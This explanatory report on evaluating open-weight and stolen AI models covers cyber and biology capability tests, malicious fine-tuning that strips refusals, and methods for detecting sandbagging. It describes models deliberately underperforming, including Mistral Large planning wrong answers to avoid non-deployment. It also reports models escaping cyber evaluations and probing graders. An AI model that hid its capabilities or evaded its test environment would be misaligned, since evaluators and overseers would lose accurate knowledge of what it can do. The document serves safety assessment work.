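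On the range, K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a February model that averaged 16 steps and completed no runs when AISI tested it in the spring. This suggests a lag of about five months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated lags of four to seven months for two other open-weight models, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed about six months for K3's abilities overall. K3's weak cyber results therefore look less surprising beside these estimates than beside its scores on popular benchmarks.

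The Decoder suggested that K3 might have learned from the answers of stronger models, which could raise its scores on popular tests more than its underlying ability. The cyber results don't establish this, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills than into the subjects that popular benchmarks cover. Z.ai, by comparison, trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

### What one success in ten means

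K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. They didn't claim to know how often it would succeed. Ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

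At the lower limit, ten attempts would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, they would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the agencies' result, and the practical consequences vary greatly across that range. The last column below uses $85 per attempt, which UK AISI gave as the approximate cost of a full run with Opus 4.6. K3's cost may differ.

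| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts | Average attempts per success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 333 | $28,000 |
| 10% | 65% | 10 | $850 |
| 45% | More than 99% | 2.2 | $190 |

The middle row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. So if K3's true success rate is 10%, a second team that repeated the ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of seeing no successes. That team might report that K3 could not complete the range, and would seem to contradict the first team even though both had tested the same model in the same way.

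The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. That is roughly true on a range, where each run starts afresh. It is less true of repeated attacks on one company, because whatever stopped the first attack may also stop the next nine, and a failed attack may alert the defenders. Attacks on many different companies are closer to independent, but the companies' networks will not be equally easy to attack.

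The sample is small but still supports the claim that K3 was weaker than the best American model. If the two were equally good, a gap as wide as 1 completed run against 7 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The average number of steps adds to this evidence because it includes the failed runs. K3's nine incomplete runs must have averaged about 15 steps to bring its overall average to 17.

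However, an assessor can't tell from a step count why a run stopped. UK AISI points out that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or lose track of a long plan. The difference matters for predicting what an attacker could do, because a better scaffold might fix poor planning more easily than missing skill. An assessor with more time could start the model just after the point where it usually stops. If it then continues easily, it lacked only the skill for that step.

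The result applies to one version of K3. In October, Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. The weights had not been released when Maier (2026) described the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and nobody outside the company could check the claim. Even if it is true, anyone who downloaded the original K3 can keep using it.

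### A threat that takes longer to test

The agencies could test K3 in a week because a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, which can run many attempts at once and score the results automatically. The corresponding question in biology is whether a model would help an untrained person do the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. To answer it directly, researchers have to recruit people and wait while they work in a laboratory.

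Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026. Of those who had help from AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the fear that AI models help novices complete such work.

The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would have roughly doubled the novices' success rate, so the trial can't rule out a doubling. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

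The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for beginners, since nearly everyone who had one still failed. It didn't test K3 or any other 2026 model, and no comparable trial of newer models seems to have been published. Novices would still need materials and manual skill, which a model can't supply, but newer models may give better advice and might help them notice and correct their mistakes. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills that novices lack.

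Written tests are quicker but measure only planning. In a study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean about 34% of the model group did. Such a large effect on planning is compatible with little or no effect on finishing the work. An assessor with a captured model and one week could run a written test, but should report the result as evidence about plans and not about the ability to produce a virus.

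### Keeping a cyber test isolated

Cyber tests are faster, but they carry a risk that a written biology test does not, because the model acts on computers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face systems. CSIS reports that other frontier models have since escaped controlled cyber evaluations. An assessor should therefore plan for the possibility that the model will attack the test environment.

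Milder attempts like this seem common. The audit of ExploitBench runs found 19 cases in which models tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write files outside their permitted folder. The environment blocked all of them. These attempts don't necessarily mean the models were trying to escape, since a model told to capture flags may target the grader as another way to get them.

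The machines the model acts on should have no route to the internet or to the assessor's ordinary network, and should hold no real passwords or personal data. The grader should run separately, with permissions the model can't change. Somebody outside the test environment should keep the logs and watch them during the run, with the authority and the means to shut everything down. If the model does something it wasn't permitted to do, the assessor should stop the test and find out how that was possible before starting again. The assessor should also wipe or discard the machines afterwards, because the model may have altered them.

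Full isolation is easier with captured weights than with a hosted model, because a hosted model requires a connection to somebody else's service throughout the test. Isolation also matters more for a captured model, because the assessor may not know who has altered it.

Isolation makes a test less realistic. A real attacker's model can look things up online and download tools, so a model that fails in isolation might succeed with internet access. The assessor can partly compensate by copying manuals, software packages and vulnerability databases onto the isolated network beforehand. The findings should list whatever is still missing next to the score, because it is another reason to treat a failure as a lower bound on the model's capability.

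## gpt-oss, 2025: what a model can do after its safeguards are removed

The government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 used the models as their developers had trained them, with any refusals intact, but anyone who holds the weights can train those refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A closed model loses this advantage once someone steals its weights.

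Removing refusals is already common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel article on terrorist misuse, Hadley (2026) describes a pilot test that found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to stop them refusing.

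The assessor therefore has to estimate what a model could do for someone who has removed its refusals and perhaps trained it for harmful work. OpenAI made such an estimate for gpt-oss in 2025, before publicly releasing its weights.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, which they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had mostly reported only how often their open models refused unsafe requests.

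The imagined attacker has technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker sounds more like a well-funded company or a state agency than a lone criminal. OpenAI also used the in-house software it uses to train its own reasoning models, so in that respect the simulated attacker was stronger than almost any real one.

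Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals. It then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and could still do as well as before on GPQA, a science test. They then trained one copy for biology, with web browsing, and another for cyberattacks, using hacking puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and a little extra training wouldn't change this.

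They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as a serious danger. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. If gpt-oss was still no better than o3 after malicious fine-tuning, it was probably below High as well.

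### Large gains in biology, small ones in hacking

Refusals had hidden a lot of the model's biological knowledge. On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline. The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

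| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
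| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

On ProtocolQA, every model also scored below the median expert, who got 42%. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Removing refusals is the cheap part, so a thief with far less than a million dollars might get much of the same benefit.

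The original gpt-oss refused none of the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles slightly, but the gain could be due to chance and left it 3 points below o3. Browsing hardly helped either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four points.

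Every model scored 0% on their five simulated networks without help, so those results can't show whether the training made any difference. With hints, models had some success according to the study but none according to the model card. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, which may explain the disagreement. The difference in versions probably also explains why o3 leads the know-how test in the model card but trails by a point in the study.

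### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to what people could already do with other open models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Outsiders can't easily check the first conclusion. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The case that models of this kind were below High therefore depended heavily on that one test. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training data aimed at ProtocolQA, and it replaced a version of the test that had overestimated performance. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered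 thresholds" for High in biology but didn't tell METR what they were. Readers can see roughly how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either was to the High threshold.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR and two other outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11.

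The second conclusion, about marginal risk, depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI wrote that they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. The same weights would have looked less reassuring a few weeks earlier. But Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, which probably made those models look weaker than they could be and the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was.

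Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out a problem with relying on marginal risk. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the absolute danger keeps rising.

Newer models have surpassed all four comparison models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have overtaken R1-0528 and K2, and GLM-5.2 has overtaken Qwen3 Thinking. V4 Pro also roughly matched GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to o3, in CAISI's tests. This makes gpt-oss less worrying, since a criminal can now download a better model. But the study's reassuring results don't apply to the newer models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable worst-case study of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or K3.

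### What tampering finds that prompts miss

OpenAI changed the weights because it expected attackers to do so. Tampering with a model can also reveal more about it than only asking it questions. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much more in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They applied eight published "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget a subject, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. They saved each method's model at eight stages of training and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

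They then tried to bring the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five were searches for a prompt that would recover it, and six were tampering attacks, which alter the weights or the model's internal activity while it runs. They measured recovery with a four-option multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores 25%. The results for five of the models follow.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
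|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering raised the score of the model protected by representation rerouting by 40 points, almost to the level of the original model. The best prompt raised it by only two, so a tester with only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge had been erased. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it severely damaged the model, whose conversation score fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

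Sixteen steps of further training reversed the effects of every unlearning method that had left the model usable. So little training could hardly have taught the model the subject from scratch, so the knowledge must have remained in the model in a form that the prompts didn't elicit.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering with a model can show what undiscovered prompts might bring out of it. For each model, they compared the better of two kinds of further training with the best of five prompt attacks. Training did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. It also did as well or better on 60 of the 65 against a private prompt attack from UK AISI, which most of the team couldn't see. A tester can therefore usually treat the result of further training as an upper estimate of what a clever prompt could bring out.

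Tampering results were less useful for precise prediction. Adding them to a statistical model raised the correlation between the predicted and actual success of the strongest prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83, when the statistical model used four attacks as predictors. The 65 models tested were all variants of one small model, and a frontier model may behave differently. In a second experiment, on nine models that other people had tuned mostly to refuse harmful requests, training attacks again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

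Tampering results are also lower bounds on what a model can do. The two kinds of training performed differently across models, so a tester who tried only one would have underestimated some models.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

An assessment of a stolen or open model should report scores both with refusals in place and with them removed. The first score applies to honest users and to businesses that run the model unchanged, and the second applies to a thief. Reporting only the first can mislead, as it would have for gpt-oss, which scored zero on long biology answers with refusals in place.

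A third result, after training for the harmful task itself, shows how much an attacker could add to what the model already knew. METR had asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from lack of skill, and the published study includes scores for a version that OpenAI had trained only to stop refusing. Anyone deciding how quickly to respond to a theft needs this breakdown, because a thief can remove refusals much sooner than he can assemble a team and a specialist dataset.

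Attackers could use such results to choose which models are worth the effort. This objection to publishing is weaker for an open model, which attackers can test themselves, than for a stolen model that few people have. For a stolen model, a developer might reasonably give the full results to governments and publish a summary. Attackers can't learn from the scores alone how to achieve them, but Wallace and colleagues considered whether a description of the training would help attackers copy it. They published only a high-level description and kept the altered weights private.

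CAISI's 2026 assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 don't include versions with the model-level safeguards removed. This may not matter much for hacking, because K3 attempted the tasks UK AISI and CAISI set it even with its safeguards in place. It's still unknown how much K3 would gain from training on such tasks. The small gain for gpt-oss suggests it would gain little, but that is one result from a much weaker model.

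The gap is more serious in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions and CAISI didn't check the answers it received. CAISI's results therefore can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone working on a weapon if its refusals were removed.

### Whether filtering the training data leaves less to recover

A developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training, instead of training the model to refuse. A thief then can't recover the knowledge just by switching off refusals, because the model never learned it.

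In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, including many harmless ones. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

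One comparison in that study helps distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. When the team trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, the safeguards added after the original training quickly stopped working. The same training did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology at all.

The ten thousand training steps cost little because the models were small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50, assuming that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use them. If the same amount of text were enough for a model a hundred times larger, and the hardware ran as efficiently, the cost would be about $5,000. The real cost would probably be higher, but even a much higher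 cost could fit easily within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

Maiwald and colleagues got a similar result with models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then measured how much training on those proteins it took to restore the lost performance. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, that training cost $47 to $79. Filtering reduced performance more in larger models and cost more to undo, so it may protect larger models somewhat better, but they tested no models near the size of a frontier model.

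OpenAI tried a milder version on gpt-oss, with less success. It applied a filter for the most hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the data. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. This is probably because half of a large dataset still covers most topics, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject altogether. The comparison does not measure the effect of the filter for hazardous material, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

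Even thorough filtering of the training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. They argue that a model adds little here, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a capable model that could combine many technical papers and explain them to a novice, which the experiment didn't test.

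Filtering may also be unsuitable for limiting hacking skills. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

Several developers have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Developers' documents are therefore little help in judging how well a particular filter worked, and an assessor with a stolen model should test any claim of filtering.

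### Better-funded and later attackers

OpenAI's study provides good evidence about attackers using 2025 methods with the assumed budget or less. OpenAI had better training software and staff than almost any such attacker would have, and several different approaches to improving the model's hacking ability added little. Despite its title, the study doesn't set an upper limit on what gpt-oss can do, and according to the model card, the cyber scores are probably lower bounds.

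The evidence is weaker for richer attackers. A state could spend far more than a few million dollars improving a stolen model without having to build its own. For example, it could resume general training on large amounts of biology text, including the material OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues list this among the things they did not try.

An attacker may also benefit from retraining that someone else has paid for. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. Anyone could use those weights for free, so an attacker's own budget would no longer be the limit. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions did not cover this case.

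The study may also underestimate what gpt-oss could do with better methods. Many of the model's failures in hacking had little to do with security knowledge. It managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds, and better ones might correct some of these faults. The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of the software on his own machine could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably raise an alarm.

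Better scaffolds and training methods matter less for gpt-oss than they might seem to, because an attacker can apply them to a newer, stronger open model. A stolen flagship, however, may be months ahead of any model people can download. Until open models catch up, each improvement in methods adds to what the thief can do and others can't. The developer still has its own copy of the weights and may already have a version without refusals, so it can repeat the worst-case study whenever a better method appears.

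## Models trained to hide capabilities: whether an assessor finds them

OpenAI could see that gpt-oss was refusing, so it knew to train the refusals away and test again. A model can instead give a plausible wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly, leaving the assessor no obvious reason to look further.

### Three explanations for a low score

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the assessor elicited it badly, or that the model is sandbagging. Researchers usually reserve "sandbagging" for underperformance that serves a purpose. A developer might want to understate a model's abilities to avoid regulation, or a model might have learned that high scores lead to retraining. An ability can also be hidden by accident, for instance when a developer tries to make a model forget a subject but only suppresses the knowledge.

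*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. The ability is hidden from an assessor who doesn't know a prompt that works.

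An assessor can rule out inability only if the model does well after a change too small to have taught it the task. Telling bad elicitation from sandbagging is harder, because a better set-up can fix either. The best clue is whether the model performs differently when it is being tested.

| Explanation | Better prompt or tools | Same questions without signs of a test | Brief training on a few correct solutions |
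|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | Little change | No change | Little change, or slow improvement |
| Badly elicited | Score rises | No change | Score jumps |
| Sandbagging | May not change | Score may rise | Score usually jumps |

The comparison in the third column appears in *Propensities Please* (2026), which describes giving a model data-analysis questions with and without a note that high scorers will have abilities removed. The questions are harmless and the model's ability on them is known, which may not be true of a weapons test. But the comparison measures only how ready the model is to underperform, and a model that is ready to do so may still have no dangerous capabilities to hide.

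*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes another way to detect hidden knowledge, taken from forensic psychology. Someone who knows nothing about a subject scores about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 100 such questions, a guesser would score 15 or less only about 1% of the time. This test failed to catch models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were instructed to underperform, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), 58% of the answers fell on options E and F. Such a skew can also indicate sandbagging, but perhaps only when it is done clumsily.

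### Password-locked models

With a real model, nobody can be sure which explanation is right. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured each model's hidden ability by giving it the password, then tried to recover that ability without the password, as an assessor would have to.

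The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the four main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For the three tasks with long answers, further training on a single correct worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than 4. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides so little information to learn from.

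Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The model must already have had those abilities, as with the "unlearned" biology that Che and colleagues recovered.

Recovery was incomplete or failed under several conditions:

- **Weak demonstrations.** Solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised scores above that model's own level but often left them far below the locked model's full ability, however many solutions the researchers used.
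- **Demonstrations the model couldn't imitate well.** On the code-fault task, a large gap remained even with good reference answers.
- **The wrong subject.** Training on a kind of problem that the lock had not covered did little to remove it.
- **No demonstrations.** Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, recovered most of the ability on some tasks. It did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

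The weak-demonstration result matters for frontier models because an assessor may have nothing better than an older model's solutions to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that this result weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

### The auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models were locked, and on which tasks. An assessor knows neither, and also has to avoid flagging models that aren't hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, working at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic.

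A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team had the weights, the test transcripts and a small trusted model for comparison, but no training data. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct solutions per test. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

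| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worst sandbagger. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required it to put at least 90% on a sandbagger to win, but most of its classifications were still wrong.

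**Reading transcripts** had caught one of two sandbaggers, without false alarms, in an easier practice game. In the real game, it revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar but raised many suspicions about the honest models. An automated reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy as looking calibrated to seem neither weak nor strong. Yew aroused suspicion by repeating commands that had already failed. This is normal for a small model, but the blue team had expected better from a model of Yew's apparent size.

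**Changing the prompt** produced most of the first-phase mistakes. The team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Some honest models improved more than Cedar. The one success was an 8-point rise for Oak on the hacking puzzles. However, the team was even more suspicious of Oak on a reasoning test where it was not hiding any ability.

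Asking a model outright whether it sandbagged seems no more reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 such questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrongly answered yes to 6.

**Probes**, which the team trained to tell honest from dishonest statements by a model's internal activity, did better. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and lower ones when Taylor and colleagues later supplied the password. But they also gave high readings for Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The blue team couldn't tell which readings to believe, so it largely ignored them, including its best evidence about Cedar.

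**Training on one correct solution** to a problem from the same test worked best. It raised Cedar above its unlocked performance and changed the blue team's mind about that model. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all or train any model on the hacking puzzles, where Oak would have improved by about 35 points. If the team had finished, it would probably have judged four of the five models correctly.

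This method also produces false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, so the team continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example, so the example taught them to win rather than uncovering a hidden ability. Even Oak's jump was larger than the ability it was hiding, since the password added only 13 points.

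Training on a different test helped reveal Cedar's hidden capabilities but not those of Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing had revealed a lot about gpt-oss's capabilities, but it didn't raise the scores of either Cedar or Oak. An assessor who has removed a model's refusals therefore can't assume that the model is unable to do the tasks it still fails.

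Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and they recommend training on the test task before relying on a low score. They give no general detection rate. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, and both final sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) tests a method that doesn't require correct solutions. The method adds small random numbers to a model's weights and reruns the test. This should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds the performance down before it damages the ability itself, in which case the score rises.

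They tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and divided the best noisy score by the score without noise:

φ = m / b

Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it wasn't trained on. The model with a ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on these school science questions, so the below-chance test would have detected the sandbagging with much less work.

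Most of these models were following an instruction to do badly, but two password-locked ones also had high ratios, of 3.1 and 5.0. The method was much weaker on the models in the auditing games. Their ratio averaged 1.09 on tests that a model sandbagged and 1.04 on the others. The two teams ran the procedure slightly differently, but a ratio of 1.09 would not have stood out among Tice and colleagues' honest models.

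Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Exploration Hacking* with 14-billion-parameter models. They had trained these models to underperform in certain contexts, and the models resisted reinforcement learning. Moderate noise temporarily improved the hidden programming ability but degraded performance elsewhere. However, they added noise only to the small set of extra weights that stored this training, and an assessor who receives one merged set of weights can't single those out.

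Training on correct solutions also worked on these models. Ten training steps raised accuracy on a biology test from 80% to 98%. In programming, the researchers restored full performance in 80 to 100 steps, using a smaller model's solutions, which they had filtered for quality. This makes Greenblatt and colleagues' warning about weak demonstrators less serious, since a weaker model may be good enough if the assessor can recognise and keep its good answers.

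### Newer signals

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, look for sandbagging using the exam-marking statistics that CAISI applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, whatever its total score. With false alarms fixed at 10%, this check flagged at least 80% of cases in which a model had changed its behaviour on some of the questions. It flagged only 35% of cases in which the model had changed on all of them, because a model that does worse on everything looks like a weaker model. Rivera and colleagues tested refusals rather than abilities, so these rates may not carry over to hidden abilities.

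In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared four open models when they answered honestly and when they were instructed to sandbag, and identified the attention heads whose coordination with related heads fell most during sandbagging. Switching those heads off recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random ones, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But to find the heads, the researchers had to observe the model when they knew it was answering honestly, and an assessor who could arrange that would already know most of what they were trying to find out.

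### Whether laboratory models resemble real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. A password lock is a simple rule, and real sandbagging might depend on context in more complicated ways or resist training. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they first trained their models to do the tasks well, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to elicit.

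They tested part of this objection by locking models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards. Those models could still be unlocked, though it took two to four times as many examples. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the models had only 18 million parameters and performed a toy task.

In one case, nobody told the model to underperform. Tice and colleagues gave Mistral Large 30 mathematics problems in a set-up where it also read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of them right, and its written reasoning included the plan to "provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range". Two noisy copies scored 100%. These were the best of about 500 noisy runs, so luck could have helped, but a model that is right two-thirds of the time would get all 30 right at least once in only about 0.3% of such searches.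 Because the researchers planted the note, the case does not show that a model would underperform without such an incentive.

Sandbagging of this sort may be easier to catch than sandbagging that has been trained in. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) analysed 2,419 deliberately wrong answers from two unmodified models and found none in which the written reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging. Cedar and Oak could sandbag without reasoning about it because the red team had trained them directly to do so. Taylor and colleagues accept that this setup is too pessimistic about today's models, though future models may not need to write their plans down.

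The objection matters less if the assessor suspects that an adversary altered the model before letting it be captured. That adversary would be doing roughly what the red team did, so the laboratory results are quite a good guide. They are a rough guide at best if the concern is that the model learned to sandbag on its own.

### What an assessor of a stolen model could use

None of these methods needs the original training data. Their other requirements vary.

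| Method | Needed besides the weights and the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct solutions | At least one good solution to the same kind of task, and hardware for training | Can also improve honest models |
| Adding noise | Hundreds of repeated tests | Gave only a weak signal in the auditing games |
| Probes | Examples of honest and dishonest statements, and ordinary text for calibration | False alarms from harmless habits |
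| Answer patterns | Results from many other models on the same questions | Misses a model that is worse at everything |
| Reading written reasoning | Nothing | Misses sandbagging that needs no reasoning |

Lacking a trusted reference model is a limited handicap. The blue team had one, but it was misleading as a guide to prompting, because honest models respond to different prompts than models trained to hide capabilities. The rules also barred the team from identifying the public models from which the five were built, whereas a real assessor could use the provenance tests that linked Miqu to Llama 2. If a captured model's parent is public and scores far higher on the same test, that is strong evidence that something has gone wrong with the copy, though not that anyone intended it. A stolen flagship model will usually have no public parent, but the developer that lost it can compare a recovered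 copy with its own.

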